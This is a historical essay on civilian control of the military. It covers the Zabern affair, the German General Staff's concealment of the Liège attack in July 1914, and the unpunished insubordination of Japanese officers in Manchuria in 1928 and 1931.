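Schad, who was nineteen, later explained to a court-martial how he had chosen whom to arrest. According to *All About Zabren* (1914), a report in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, he said that the first man, a bank clerk, had laughed at him. When the presiding officer asked whether he had seen the man laugh, Schad said he had not but had suspected it. He had also forced open several front doors. Reuter testified that the crowd numbered forty or fifty, perhaps a hundred, and that he had stood beside Schad to give the command to fire if necessary.

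On 2 December, during an exercise in the village of Dettweiler, Forstner tried to arrest Karl Blank, a lame journeyman shoemaker, for laughing at the soldiers, and cut him across the head with his sabre. Blank was the only person wounded in the whole affair.

### What the civil authorities could do

Georg Mahl, the district administrator, was the senior civilian in Zabern. When Reuter threatened to proclaim martial law, Mahl replied that only the emperor could do so. He had the police keep order, asked factory owners to calm their workers and asked the young officers to stay off the streets. When he met Schad leading a patrol, he told him that he had no right to arrest anyone. But Mahl could not give orders to Schad, a lieutenant, or Reuter, a colonel.

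Mahl was in Strasbourg on 28 November. According to *Die Affäre von Zabern 1913 aus badischer Sicht* (Oesterle, 2013), he had a dinner engagement there that evening with Mandel, a senior civil official, and General Berthold von Deimling, who commanded the army corps to which the regiment belonged. When someone telephoned Mandel with the news, he asked Deimling to order Reuter to release the prisoners, but Deimling refused. The officials responsible for public order in Zabern were with the one man nearby who could free the prisoners, but they could only ask him to do so.

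The civilians shared some of the blame. Mahl and Colonel Reuter were on bad terms, and Mahl refused to call on Reuter because the governor had instructed him to make the colonel come to him. The gendarmes, who answered to the civil administration, had once suggested requesting troops, but were told that the gendarmerie must not embarrass itself.

Wedel had no more success higher up. He asked to see the emperor, who was hunting foxes in Baden, but Wilhelm wanted to hear from the army first and told him to write instead. Wilhelm thought the affair concerned his command prerogative. On 29 November he telegraphed that the civil authorities had failed, and that the corps commander rather than the governor was mainly responsible for order in the province. Wedel got a hearing on 5 December. It lasted 45 minutes, and people in the park outside could hear him shouting at Deimling and the emperor.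 Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did not support him.

### The order of 1820

Article 36 of the Prussian constitution let the army act against unrest only when the civil authorities requested it, unless a law made an exception. Reuter had received no such request. The jurist Karl Kormann, who was sympathetic to the army, went through the other possible justifications in *Die Rechtsfrage von Zabern* (Kormann, 1914):

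| Possible justification | Who could use it | The difficulty at Zabern |
|---|---|---|
| State of siege because of unrest | The emperor | He had not declared one |
| Emergency powers under a law of 1892 for Alsace-Lorraine | Local commanders | They applied only in war or under imminent enemy attack |
| Cabinet order of 17 October 1820 | The military commander, on his own judgement | It was probably no longer valid |
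| Self-defence and citizen's arrest | Anyone | They covered only attackers and people caught committing an offence |

Szlanta writes that Reuter proclaimed a state of siege. Kormann, relying on newspaper reports of the trial, writes that Reuter considered doing so, but looked up the law of 1892 and found that it gave him no such power. Reuter then turned to the order of 1820.

That order allowed a commander to intervene unasked if he conscientiously found that the civil authorities were waiting too long to request help and were no longer strong enough to restore calm. Prussia had never published it in its collection of laws. Kormann thought that Article 36 had abolished it in 1850, if an act of 1837 had not already done so. Gerhard Anschütz, a leading constitutional lawyer, attacked the army's conduct in print without knowing that the order existed.

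The army did know about the order. The war ministry had reminded commanders of it in 1851 and, with the monarch's approval, put it into the service regulations on the use of weapons. During unrest in Berlin a few years before Zabern, the war ministry held that the order was valid, while the interior ministry refused to pass it on to its own officials. Nobody made the two ministries agree, so a colonel and a district administrator could each follow his own ministry's view of the law and reach opposite conclusions about who was in charge of a street.

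Even if the order was valid, it is hard to see how it covered a crowd of forty to a hundred people. The Spectator (1914) reported that the only evidence of insolence at the trial was of children and boys jeering, whistling and hooting. Reuter was not following an army-wide practice either. In 1907 the commander of another corps, Moritz von Bissing, had told his officers in a secret decree, *Die preussische Armee und die inneren Unruhen*, that the police would generally be enough to handle demonstrations and that troops must not serve merely to reinforce them.

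Kormann thought the army needed a better legal basis than an order no longer in force or the rights of a private citizen. He argued that any public institution may remove whatever disrupts its work, without a specific law, as when soldiers close off a training ground. This would have justified clearing the square outside the barracks, but not locking people up for interrogation. It would have justified patrols in the town only if the insults were aimed at the army as a whole and not at particular officers. The theory's weakness is that the officers who felt insulted would decide, at least at first, whether the insult was to the army.

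### The Reichstag's censure

The Reichstag debated the affair on 3 and 4 December. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Parliament Debates the Zabern Affair (1913)*, Bethmann Hollweg admitted that the Alsatians felt genuinely insulted and left the judges to decide whether anyone had broken the law. But he insisted that the army had a duty to protect itself and that "the uniform must be respected under all circumstances". The war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, was more aggressive, describing the protests and press reports as a campaign to gain unlawful influence over the authorities' decisions.

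Konstantin Fehrenbach of the Catholic Centre Party, an old schoolfriend of Deimling, put aside his prepared speech and answered that Germany was finished if its army did not have to obey the law. On 4 December the deputies resolved by 293 votes to 54, with four abstentions, that the chancellor's handling of the matter did not reflect the view of the Reichstag. Their rules had allowed such a vote only since 1912, and this was the first time they had censured a chancellor.

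Bethmann Hollweg stayed in office. Only the emperor could dismiss him, so the resolution had no legal effect. Szlanta thinks the vote even strengthened him, because Wilhelm was pleased with how he had defended the crown's rights.

### The courts-martial

Soldiers were tried in military courts, including for offences against civilians. On 19 December a court-martial sentenced Forstner to 43 days' detention for wounding Blank, a shoemaker. Forstner appealed, and in January a higher military court acquitted him, ruling that he had believed himself in danger. Blank was disabled and Forstner had soldiers with him, although Kormann, after reading the trial reports, denied that Blank had been a harmless bystander.

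Reuter and Schad stood trial in Strasbourg from 5 to 10 January 1914 for usurping civil authority, unlawful arrest, use of force and entering people's homes. The court heard 143 witnesses and acquitted both men. Szlanta reports that the court found they had acted out of necessity. *The Zabern Trouble*, a news agency cable, said they were acquitted because the police had failed, which left Reuter to protect his officers' honour and prevent bloodshed.

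Kormann reached the same verdict for a different reason. He thought Reuter had usurped civil authority, but that a court could not punish him because he had believed, with some reason, that the order of 1820 was valid. This reasoning was fair to Reuter, but it also meant that as long as the army kept an invalid order in its regulations, any officer who followed it had a defence.

The people he had arrested could still sue for damages. By March 1914 more than twenty civil suits were pending, some from people who said the night in the cellar had ruined their health. The army wanted to settle, and Wedel estimated the total cost at no more than 2,500 marks. Newspapers reported that the army would offer each plaintiff 50 marks (Kożuchowski, 2024, *Press coverage of the Zabern affair (1913–1914) in Prussian partition*).

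### Was the army above the law?

Oesterle and Szlanta both see Zabern as proof of the army's privileged position, and what happened to those involved supports this view. Wilhelm gave Reuter the Order of the Red Eagle, and admirers sent him 65,000 letters and postcards. Deimling kept his command. Wedel asked to leave, and the emperor replaced him with Johann von Dallwitz, a hardline Prussian conservative.

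The affair can also be seen as a sign that parliament and the press were becoming stronger. A small-town newspaper had exposed what a lieutenant said inside a barracks, and within two weeks all fourteen Polish newspapers that Kożuchowski studied, several hundred kilometres away, were covering it. All the parties except the conservatives and antisemites condemned the army. Conservatives were alarmed. In the Prussian upper house Count Yorck accused the Reichstag of trying to follow England's example, according to another cable, *Control of German Army*, and the house called on the chancellor to be less submissive to the Reichstag. A general withdrew the patrols on 1 December, before the debate had begun, and in January the emperor transferred Reuter and Forstner to other units.

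The regiment left for a training ground on 7 December, three days after the censure, but its removal is weaker evidence of a concession than the timing suggests. Szlanta explains that Wilhelm and Deimling wanted to hurt the town's businesses as well as prevent further incidents. The regiment returned in April.

The change in the rules on military force was a real gain. Bethmann Hollweg was still defending the order of 1820 in the Reichstag on 23 January. In March the emperor issued a new regulation, *Vorschrift über den Waffengebrauch des Militärs* (1914), which barred the army from intervening in matters that belonged to the civil authorities unless they first requested troops. He probably would not have done this without the public outcry. But as Oesterle points out, he issued the regulation as a command to the army, without the government or the Reichstag. It therefore depended on the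 same power that he had invoked to protect Reuter, and he could withdraw it in the same way.

The press and parliament forced the emperor to respond, but he still decided how. He improved the rules but refused to hold anyone responsible for what had already happened. War broke out in the summer of 1914, so we cannot know whether a similar incident would have ended differently.

### The limits of parliament's power

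The Reichstag could question ministers, publicize what had happened and pass a censure. It could not discipline or transfer an officer, overturn a court-martial's verdict or dismiss the chancellor. It could propose a law on the use of troops against civilians, but Prussia could veto it in the Federal Council. In January the deputies set up a committee to define the army's powers, but it broke up within weeks without a result.

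The deputies still had their vote on the budget. On 9 December the Social Democrats proposed refusing the chancellor's budget to force him out, and only the Polish deputies supported them. Most of the 293 wanted the army to obey the law but were not prepared to start a fight over who governed Germany, like the one the Prussian deputies had started in 1862 and lost. The Reichstag's power over money did have one effect without being used. According to Szlanta, the emperor gave up the idea of permanently moving the regiment out of Zabern because the move would have been very expensive and the Reichstag would certainly not have paid for it.

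## Who sees and approves the war plan: Germany, July 1914

When Germany went to war in August 1914, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had long known that the army would march through neutral Belgium, but not that it planned to storm the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilizing. War plans were a command matter, so the General Staff decided how much to tell him.

### The plan

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. In December 1905 Count Schlieffen, then chief of the General Staff, wrote a memorandum for his successor, the younger Moltke. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), he wanted to send the German armies through Belgium and the Netherlands, around the French border fortresses, and destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilization. The troops would then turn on Russia, though nobody ever worked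 out this second part. Defeat by Japan and a revolution had left Russia very weak in 1905, but by about 1910 it could mobilize much faster.

Moltke kept the march through Belgium but left out the Netherlands. In his *Erinnerungen* (1922), a collection of his papers, he explains that he did not want to drive the Dutch to the enemy's side and that he wanted a neutral country through which Germany could trade if Britain blockaded it. But the right wing of his army now had to pass through a narrow gap between Aachen and the Dutch border, and Liège stood in its way. He therefore planned to seize the city by surprise, mainly to capture its railway line to Aachen intact.

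| Day of mobilization | Date in 1914 | What the plan required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 August | A division from Trier occupies Luxembourg to secure its railways |
| 4 | 5 August | Surprise attack on Liège |
| About 40 | About 10 September | Schlieffen's target for defeating France |
| Afterwards | | The main force moves east |

Until 1913 the General Staff also had a plan for deploying mainly against Russia. Moltke cancelled it that year, which left Germany with no current plan for fighting Russia without attacking France first.

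Moltke was not confident of a quick victory. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg draws on Stig Förster's research to show how pessimistic some planners were. In 1905 Moltke predicted that a war with France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle", and some General Staff studies concluded that the army could not surround and destroy the French. Moltke tried to build up supplies for a long war, but the war ministry stopped him.

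### What the chancellor knew

The civilians had approved the part of the plan with the gravest political consequences. 1914-1918-Online finds that they explicitly agreed to the planning and so submitted voluntarily to the army's judgement. Moltke also recalls telling the Foreign Office in earlier years that if Russia declared war and France's attitude was in doubt, Germany must declare war on France at once. He was replying to officials who had suggested that France might stay neutral if Germany fought Russia.

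Moltke concealed the planned attack on Liège from the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg. He had a military reason for this, since the attack could succeed only if the Belgians did not expect it, and he considered it risky even then. But the secrecy meant that Bethmann Hollweg did not know how little time he would have for diplomacy. Russia could, at least in principle, mobilize and then wait behind its frontier while diplomats talked, but Germany would enter neutral Luxembourg on the first day of mobilization and attack Liège, in neutral Belgium, on the fourth. Moltke's decision not to invade the Netherlands, sensible in itself, had made this haste necessary, and no politician had weighed the diplomatic consequences.

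Earlier chancellors had resisted generals who openly asked for war. Bismarck rejected the elder Moltke's calls in 1875 and 1887 for a preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows too strong. Schlieffen made a similar demand in 1905 and probably lost his post because of it. In December 1912 the younger Moltke said of a future war, "the sooner, the better", but no war followed then. A war plan limited the government's choices less visibly than an open demand for war. The chancellor could reject a proposal to attack Russia and still find in a crisis that the army had only one way to fight.

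Neither the emperor nor a council brought diplomats and generals together, so the diplomats had no occasion to ask why the eastern plan was being dropped, or the generals to ask whether the government expected to negotiate after mobilizing.

### The last week of July

On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, encouraged Austria-Hungary to act. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, describes his policy as a "calculated risk". He wanted a local war in which Austria-Hungary defeated Serbia, but he was prepared to risk a war with Russia and France to break up their partnership with Britain.

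Moltke told him plainly how the risk might turn out. In a memorandum dated 28 July in his papers, and 29 July in German History in Documents and Images' *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, he set out the sequence:

1. Austria-Hungary invades Serbia, and Russia mobilizes against it.
2. Austria-Hungary has sent only half its army against Serbia, so it must mobilize the rest.
3. Germany must then mobilize to protect its ally.
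4. Russia claims that Germany is attacking it, which obliges France to join in.

Moltke thought that little short of a miracle could now prevent a war that would destroy the civilization of almost all Europe for decades. Yet he did not recommend backing down, and he asked the government to find out quickly whether Russia and France were willing to fight, because Germany's military position was getting worse every day.

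Bethmann Hollweg tried to back down, though very late. On 29 July he learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. At three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement, saying that Germany would not let its ally drag it into "a world conflagration". Meanwhile, Moltke encouraged his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, to go to war with Russia. By Conrad's account, the Austrian foreign minister asked who was in charge in Berlin, Moltke or Bethmann Hollweg.

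Moltke had a military motive for interfering. His plan left few German troops in the east and depended on Austria-Hungary to keep the Russians busy. Yet the two general staffs' only arrangements, made in 1909, were loose. He waited until the last minute to ask the Austrians to send their main force against Russia instead of splitting it, and they refused. His messages undercut the chancellor but probably did not change the outcome. Sondhaus writes that the Austro-Hungarian ministers held to their decision to attack Serbia even after they knew it would mean war with Russia.

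Moltke also drafted the ultimatum to Belgium, although this was a job for the chancellor or the Foreign Office. Moltke says that his draft offered Belgium territory if it cooperated, and that the Foreign Office removed the offer. The final version stated that French troops intended to march through Belgium and asked for free passage for the German army, according to *Military Operations*, a British official history. Moltke had counted on the possibility that Belgium would protest but not fight. Belgium answered that it would resist an invasion by either side.

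Russia's general mobilization took effect on 31 July. Wilhelm II ordered German mobilization at 5 p.m. on 1 August, and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg countersigned the order. *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, published by German History in Documents and Images, directs the army and navy to prepare for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans". Bethmann Hollweg thus took responsibility for carrying out plans that the General Staff had for years shown him only in part.

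### The evening of 1 August

Moltke was on his way back from the palace when a messenger recalled him. He found the emperor, the chancellor, the war minister and several others in high spirits. The German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, had reported that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack the French. Wilhelm said they could simply march the whole army east.

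Moltke replied that this was impossible because deploying an army of a million men took a year of preparation. If Wilhelm insisted, Moltke said, the emperor would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without food. Wilhelm said, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," meaning the elder Moltke. Moltke also objected that France was already mobilizing and that Britain could not stop it from attacking Germany from behind. He asked that France hand over the fortresses of Verdun and Toul as a guarantee. The others rejected this because it would show distrust of Britain.

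They eventually agreed to let the deployment run as planned and then move troops east. In a telegram to George V quoted by Weapons and Warfare, Wilhelm said he could not reverse the mobilization for "technical reasons" but would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality.

Bethmann Hollweg then said that the army must on no account occupy Luxembourg, because France would see this as a threat. Moltke protested that he needed Luxembourg's railways. Without consulting him, the emperor had an aide order the division at Trier to halt, and told Moltke to use other lines. Moltke went home in tears and refused to sign the telegram confirming the order.

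At eleven that night Wilhelm summoned Moltke again. George V had replied that he knew of no such British guarantee and that Lichnowsky must have misunderstood. The emperor, who had already been in bed, told Moltke he could now do what he liked. Moltke sent the division into Luxembourg.

Moltke wrote this account without notes in November 1914, when he was ill and newly dismissed, and he warned that some of the dates might be wrong. He meant it only for his wife, who published it to defend his reputation. He had reason to make the others look foolish, but he also recorded his own humiliation.

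If his account is broadly right, the emperor and chancellor had some power over the army that evening, because they stopped an operation that the plan required within hours, over the objections of the chief of the General Staff. They gave way on the larger question because Moltke told them that the army could not do what they wanted, and they had no independent way to check this.

### Could the trains have gone east?

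In 1925 Hermann von Staab, who had headed the General Staff's railway department, published a book arguing, with tables and charts, that the railways could have carried four armies from the west to the east in 1914. HistoryNet adds that railway planners practised rerouting trains every year, and that Moltke never asked Staab whether a change was possible.

HistoryNet also says that a carefully prepared plan for an eastern attack was available, but this is misleading for August 1914, since Moltke had cancelled it the year before. The trains could perhaps have run without it, but the troops would have arrived with no current arrangements for supplying them or using them in battle. The timing was also bad, because Wilhelm wanted to change direction during the stricter part of the war plan. According to Université de Liège, the historian Christophe Bechet found that war plans were fairly strict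 about mobilization, rail transport and deployment, and much looser about operations afterwards.

Staab was also working on paper, eleven years later, and on a slightly different question. He wrote about four armies, whereas the emperor had spoken of the whole army. Moltke conceded that large forces could go east once the deployment was complete, so he and Staab differed over how soon and how safely Germany could do it. Staab's tables suggest that "impossible" was too strong, but they do not address Moltke's better argument, that a mobilized France would be standing behind the German army.

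The army would have answered differently if it had kept the eastern plan up to date, but by the evening of 1 August it was too late to update it.

### Did the plan force the war?

In the 1950s the historian Gerhard Ritter described a fateful conflict in Germany between statesmanship and the soldier's trade, in which military planning had undermined policy. A. J. P. Taylor later called the result "war by timetable". On this view, Germany had to beat France before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian preparation reduced its chances. Once Russia mobilized, Germany had to follow, and its own mobilization led directly to the invasion of Belgium, leaving too little time for diplomacy.

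The mobilization timetable put pressure on the generals, who, as Trachtenberg points out, were reacting to intelligence about Russian preparations that had begun before Russia's general mobilization. But the politicians did not act on the timetable alone. Fritz Fischer, who argued in the 1960s that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war, stressed that Bethmann Hollweg held the generals back until Russia had mobilized. The chancellor accepted a military disadvantage because he wanted Germans, including the socialists, to believe that they were defending themselves.

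Sondhaus also thinks that civilians played the key role in getting the General Staff the war it wanted. Mombauer gives the soldiers more weight, arguing that German society's exaggerated regard for the army let it decisively influence political decisions. Bethmann Hollweg's explanation in 1918 fits both views, since he had accepted a military forecast as a reason for a political choice. He said that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and that the generals had claimed Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would no longer be able to in two years.

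It is harder to show that he wanted a war with France as well as Russia. The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia. The telegram to Vienna on 30 July and the delight in the palace at news that France might stay out both count against this. They fit Jarausch's picture of a gambler better than Fischer's picture of a government set on a great war.

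Trachtenberg rejects Fischer's verdict on German guilt, yet he also doubts that military schedules prevented a peace that was nearly made. He accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut negotiations short. But the governments had begun to look seriously for a compromise only because their military preparations had made war likely, so without those preparations they might not have negotiated.

Historians also dispute the plan itself. Terence Zuber has argued since 1999 that there was never a "Schlieffen plan", and that Schlieffen's planning was flexible and basically defensive. In *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, he says that German generals used the story after the war to blame Moltke for spoiling a brilliant design. Many historians disagree, and Moltke wrote that Schlieffen had already worked out the advance through Belgium. Even if Zuber is right about Schlieffen, Germany did have a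 timetable for Luxembourg and Liège in 1914.

### What the plan ruled out

The main choices look different when taken one at a time:

| Choice | Did the plan rule it out? | What the civilians did |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain Austria-Hungary | No | Encouraged it, then tried to stop it on 30 July |
| Refuse to mobilize | No, though delay weakened the army's position | The chancellor countersigned the order |
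| Mobilize and go on negotiating | Almost entirely, because of Luxembourg and Liège | Did not know about Liège |
| Fight Russia alone | Yes, at least at first | Had heard from Moltke that France must be included |
| Fight France without invading Belgium | Yes | Had accepted the invasion in advance |

The plan does much to explain how a war over Serbia became an attack on France and Belgium within days, but it does not explain why Germany accepted the risk of a major war.

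The invasion of Belgium also made British intervention easier. Sondhaus writes that nothing before it had won over the opponents of war in the British governing party. Moltke believed that Britain would have fought sooner or later anyway, to stop Germany from dominating the continent. Wilhelm evidently disagreed. When the first attack on Liège seemed to have failed, he complained to Moltke that the move against Belgium had brought him war with England. When Moltke then reported that the city had fallen, Wilhelm smothered him with kisses.

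If Bethmann Hollweg had known about Liège, he might have pressed Vienna to compromise several days earlier, while there was still time to negotiate. He could also have asked the army to keep an eastern plan. But he had accepted the invasion of Belgium without objection, so he might have done neither. Austria-Hungary's ministers knew more, because Conrad had explained his plans to them in great detail that July, and they also chose war.

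## Who punishes unauthorized action abroad: Manchuria, 1928 to 1931

In 1914 Germany's generals waited for the emperor's order before carrying out their war plan, but Japanese officers in Manchuria twice acted without orders from Tokyo. They murdered the region's ruler in June 1928 and began to conquer the region in September 1931. No Japanese court tried anyone for either act.

Manchuria belonged to China, but Japan governed a leased territory on the region's southern coast and a strip of land along the South Manchurian Railway. The Kwantung Army guarded both and needed an order from the emperor to operate outside them.

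### The killing of Zhang Zuolin

Prime Minister Tanaka Giichi, a former general who led the Seiyūkai party, relied on the Manchurian ruler Zhang Zuolin to protect Japan's interests. But Zhang had larger ambitions and had moved his headquarters to Beijing. In the spring of 1928 the Chinese Nationalists defeated him, and Tanaka pressed him to withdraw to Manchuria. The Kwantung Army wanted to disarm Zhang's troops as they returned and remove him from power. Its commander, Muraoka Chōtarō, expected an imperial order for this around 21 May. The order never came, and he did not send his troops out without it.

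Colonel Kōmoto Daisaku, the army's senior staff officer, arranged to murder Zhang instead. Zhang's soldiers guarded his railway line from Beijing. According to the encyclopedia article *Huanggutun incident*, the only place they did not control was a bridge near Mukden where the Japanese line crossed his. Engineers from Korea laid explosives there, and on 4 June they blew up Zhang's train and killed him. The conspirators left the bodies of Chinese men nearby to suggest that Nationalist agents had done it.

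Kōmoto later gave two incompatible explanations. In 1942 he said he had planned a wider attack and assembled a brigade in Mukden, but that a staff officer unaware of the plan had sent the brigade away. The IMTFE accepted a similar version, in which the plotters wanted a new state under Japanese control with Zhang's son as its nominal head. But in a 1953 statement dictated in Chinese captivity, Kōmoto said that Muraoka and nearly all his staff had approved the killing, and that they only wanted to disorganize Zhang's army and avoid a battle with it.

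A prisoner's statement needs caution, but this one is fairly convincing about Muraoka. Kōmoto still accepted full responsibility, so he was not obviously trying to shift the blame. In 1942, by contrast, he had a reason to protect the army by claiming to have acted alone. *Daisaku Kōmoto*, another encyclopedia article, is kinder to Muraoka but does not clear him. It says that he had secretly ordered a different officer to arrange Zhang's death, and that Kōmoto replaced this plan with his own.

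### Who could prosecute Kōmoto

Under a law of 1921, the commander of an army or division headed its court-martial, which tried the people under his command, according to the National Archives of Japan's *軍法会議と「軍法会議関係文書」について*. Kita (北, 2014) writes in *昭和期にみる軍の裁きと正当性* that the commander chose the judges and prosecutors and directed the investigation and any prosecution. At a first trial, four of the five judges were combat officers, none of whom could be junior to the accused.

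Muraoka, who had himself wanted Zhang dead, therefore had the power to prosecute Kōmoto. He was a general, so only the high court-martial in Tokyo could try him, and the army minister headed that court.

The men who had laid the explosives would have been hard to convict. Orbach and Bohrer (2023), in *Let the Commander Respond*, found that Japanese military courts almost always acquitted soldiers who had obeyed a superior, even if the superior had no authority to give the order. The case therefore depended on convicting Kōmoto or someone above him.

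The independence of supreme command did not place military justice outside the government. Kita notes that the army treated it as an administrative matter under the army minister, although he thinks that in practice the courts served the commanders. Tanaka could also have tried to replace the minister. As a reserve general, he was eligible for the post himself under the 1913 rule, and as minister he could have brought the case, though this would have meant an open fight with the army.

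### Tanaka's retreat

Tanaka sent the head of the military police to Manchuria and knew by the autumn that Kōmoto was responsible. He reported to the emperor in December. According to IMTFE, he made a full report and obtained permission for a court-martial. *Daisaku Kōmoto* says he told the emperor only that the army might be involved, and promised strict action if it was.

Tanaka then told his ministers that he was determined to discipline the army, and those present agreed. Army Minister Shirakawa Yoshinori took the matter to his ministry and, according to IMTFE, suggested encouraging the General Staff to resist. He reported back that the General Staff was opposed because a trial would force the army to reveal military secrets. Some of Tanaka's civilian ministers also turned against a trial, fearing that an admission of guilt would damage Japan's position in China.

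The objection about secrets had some basis. Courts-martial had sat in private, with no defence counsel for the accused, until the law of 1921 required trials to be public in principle. But the law allowed exceptions, so a court could probably have heard the sensitive evidence behind closed doors. The General Staff had no formal part in deciding whether to prosecute, but Shirakawa chose to treat its opinion as decisive.

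The opposition did not expose the army either. *The Action Taken by Minseito* (Satō 佐藤, 2004) shows that the Minseitō, the largest opposition party, knew who had killed Zhang. The party demanded that the government publish its investigation but did not reveal the truth itself, because it feared harming the national interest. Newspapers also demanded the results, but under censorship they had to call the murder "a certain important incident in Manchuria".

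In 1929 the army treated the affair as a failure to guard the railway. It retired Muraoka, reprimanded other officers and transferred Kōmoto to the reserve. These administrative penalties required neither a trial nor a public finding that Japanese officers had killed Zhang. Tanaka's reports to the emperor had meanwhile become vague, and he resigned in early July after the emperor rebuked him.

The army had already brought down Saionji's cabinet in 1912, so it is hard to accept the later testimony of Okada Keisuke, Tanaka's navy minister, that this was the first time the army had forced its way into government policy. Soldiers had also escaped punishment for an earlier political murder abroad, the killing of Korea's queen in 1895, but in that case the army had at least held a court-martial.

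Kōmoto escaped trial because the government wanted to protect an embarrassing secret, not because he had achieved a popular conquest. His plan had failed. Zhang's son, Zhang Xueliang, took over Manchuria and in December 1928 joined the Nationalists, which was the opposite of what the Kwantung Army wanted.

### The Mukden plot

Colonel Itagaki Seishirō joined the Kwantung Army in May 1929 and took over Kōmoto's post. In May 1930 he told a friend that only force could settle Japan's disputes in Manchuria and that Japan should drive Zhang Xueliang out. Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, who planned the army's operations, agreed. Unlike Kōmoto in 1928, they prepared the whole army to act at once.

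They did not hide their preparations well. IMTFE found that the army secretly installed two heavy guns in its Mukden compound on 10 September 1931, and that from 14 September its troops held noisy night exercises beside the barracks of a Chinese brigade. At Fushun, a nearby mining town, a company commander asked the railway to have a train ready at night. He also asked local police and residents what they would do if he and his men had to leave on the 18th. At the postwar trial, the defence said he had merely guessed the date.

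Reports of the plot reached Foreign Minister Shidehara Kijūrō, who protested to Army Minister Minami Jirō. Minami sent General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu of the General Staff to stop it. Tatekawa arrived in Mukden at one in the afternoon on the 18th and dined that evening with Itagaki, who put off serious discussion until the next day. Tatekawa later told a friend that he had not wanted to interfere and had let himself be lured to an inn. He heard the firing in the distance while geisha entertained him, and then went to bed.

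The explosion at about ten o'clock did so little damage that, by the Japanese account, a train passed over the spot and reached Mukden on time. At 11.30 Japanese troops attacked the Chinese barracks and the walled city. The Kwantung Army's commander, Honjō Shigeru, was in Port Arthur and first heard of the fighting from a news agency. His staff urged him to use all his forces, and he replied, "Yes, let it be done." During the night his troops went into action along about 400 miles of railway.

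Honjō now headed the court that could have tried Itagaki and Ishiwara. His chief legal officer, Ōyama Fumio, led the team that inspected the track, and on 23 September signed a report supporting the story that the Chinese had blown it up. Kita thinks Ōyama must have known in advance that the report would be false. In 2012 Ōyama's grandson told Kita that he had once asked Ōyama about it, and that Ōyama had said only that the army was strong.

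### The Korea Army crosses the Yalu

Honjō asked the Japanese army in Korea for the reinforcements that the two armies had arranged in advance. *Japan's Attack*, a news report of the time, says that ministers insisted that the army ministry cancel the troop movement. The commander in Korea, Hayashi Senjūrō, nevertheless sent his brigade across the border into Manchuria on 21 September without the emperor's approval.

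Orbach and Bohrer quote the army's penal code of 1881, which set the death penalty for a commander who moved troops beyond his authority, unless he could not avoid it. The revised code of 1908 kept the offence but added prison as an alternative to death. Hayashi might have pleaded that he had to rescue the Kwantung Army, which had about 10,000 men against some 200,000 Chinese. But the Chinese had announced that they would not resist, and their troops were retreating. Because Hayashi was a general, only the high court-martial, which Minami headed, could try him.

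| Suspect | Head of the court that could try him | That man's own position |
|---|---|---|
| Kōmoto, 1928 | Muraoka | Had wanted Zhang killed |
| Muraoka, 1928 | Shirakawa | Encouraged resistance to a trial |
| Itagaki and Ishiwara, 1931 | Honjō | Had approved the wider attack |
| Honjō and Hayashi, 1931 | Minami | Defended the operation in cabinet |

The cabinet of Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijirō agreed the next day to pay for the crossing. Wakatsuki later explained that troops who had already crossed could not survive for a day without funds. His concern was reasonable, but the cabinet could have paid for their return to Korea, or supplied them while refusing to approve what Hayashi had done. Its unconditional agreement made it much easier for the emperor to sanction the crossing afterwards. After that, anyone prosecuting Hayashi would have had to charge him over a movement that the cabinet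 had funded and the emperor had approved.

*War in Manchuria*, a Press Association report sent from Tokyo on 23 September, reported to foreign readers that the army had apparently acted independently of the government, which had now granted it funds.

In the following days, Minami, the army minister, kept the cabinet from regaining control. Wakatsuki recalled that almost every day Minami showed him a map with a line that he said the troops would not cross. They crossed it almost every day, and Minami then assured him that the new advance would be the last.

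### What Tokyo knew in advance

The IMTFE concluded that officers of the General Staff had planned the Mukden attack together with the Kwantung Army, and named Tatekawa as the leader in Japan. Its best evidence came from the participants. Tatekawa had admitted that he did not try to stop the attack. Lieutenant Colonel Hashimoto Kingorō, who led the Cherry Society, a secret group of officers in Tokyo, had admitted several times to taking part in the plot. The court official Kido Kōichi acknowledged that he had heard as early as June of a plot by officers in Manchuria.

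Some of the tribunal's other evidence is weaker. The tribunal treated a reshuffle of officers on 1 August as a sign of preparation for war, although August was a normal month for new postings. Many people in Tokyo had also heard rumours of a plot, but that does not show that they helped to plan it.

Minami's role is particularly unclear. He denied telling Tatekawa to stop the plot, but the tribunal found from both men's other statements that he had. If so, he opposed the attack beforehand and defended it once it had begun. Evening Star's *Manchurian Crisis* (1931) reported in December 1931, after Minami had left office, that he was visiting Manchuria because he considered himself responsible, having issued the original orders for the occupation. This is hard to reconcile with IMTFE's finding that he learned of the fighting by telegram at about three in the morning. He may have meant the orders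 he gave later, or he may have been taking responsibility for officers who had acted without him.

Many historians think senior officers in Tokyo also wanted to use force in Manchuria, but not yet. That would explain why they sent someone to delay the attack and then supported it. They disagreed with Itagaki about the timing and his methods much more than about the goal.

### How disobedience became policy

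The officers first created a situation that was hard to reverse. A superior then found it easier to defend them than to admit he had lost control. The government approved the result, and the army promoted the men responsible. The 1928 killing only partly followed this course, because the government concealed it and never adopted its purpose.

| Step | 1928 | 1931 | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
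| Accomplished fact | Zhang is dead | The army holds Mukden and other towns | Secrecy in 1928; in 1931 also the independence of supreme command |
| A superior shares the blame | Muraoka | Honjō and Minami | Commanders' control of military courts, under a law the Diet had passed |
| Retroactive approval | None | The cabinet pays and the emperor sanctions | Political choice |
| Reward | A civilian career | Promotion | Choices by army leaders and governments |

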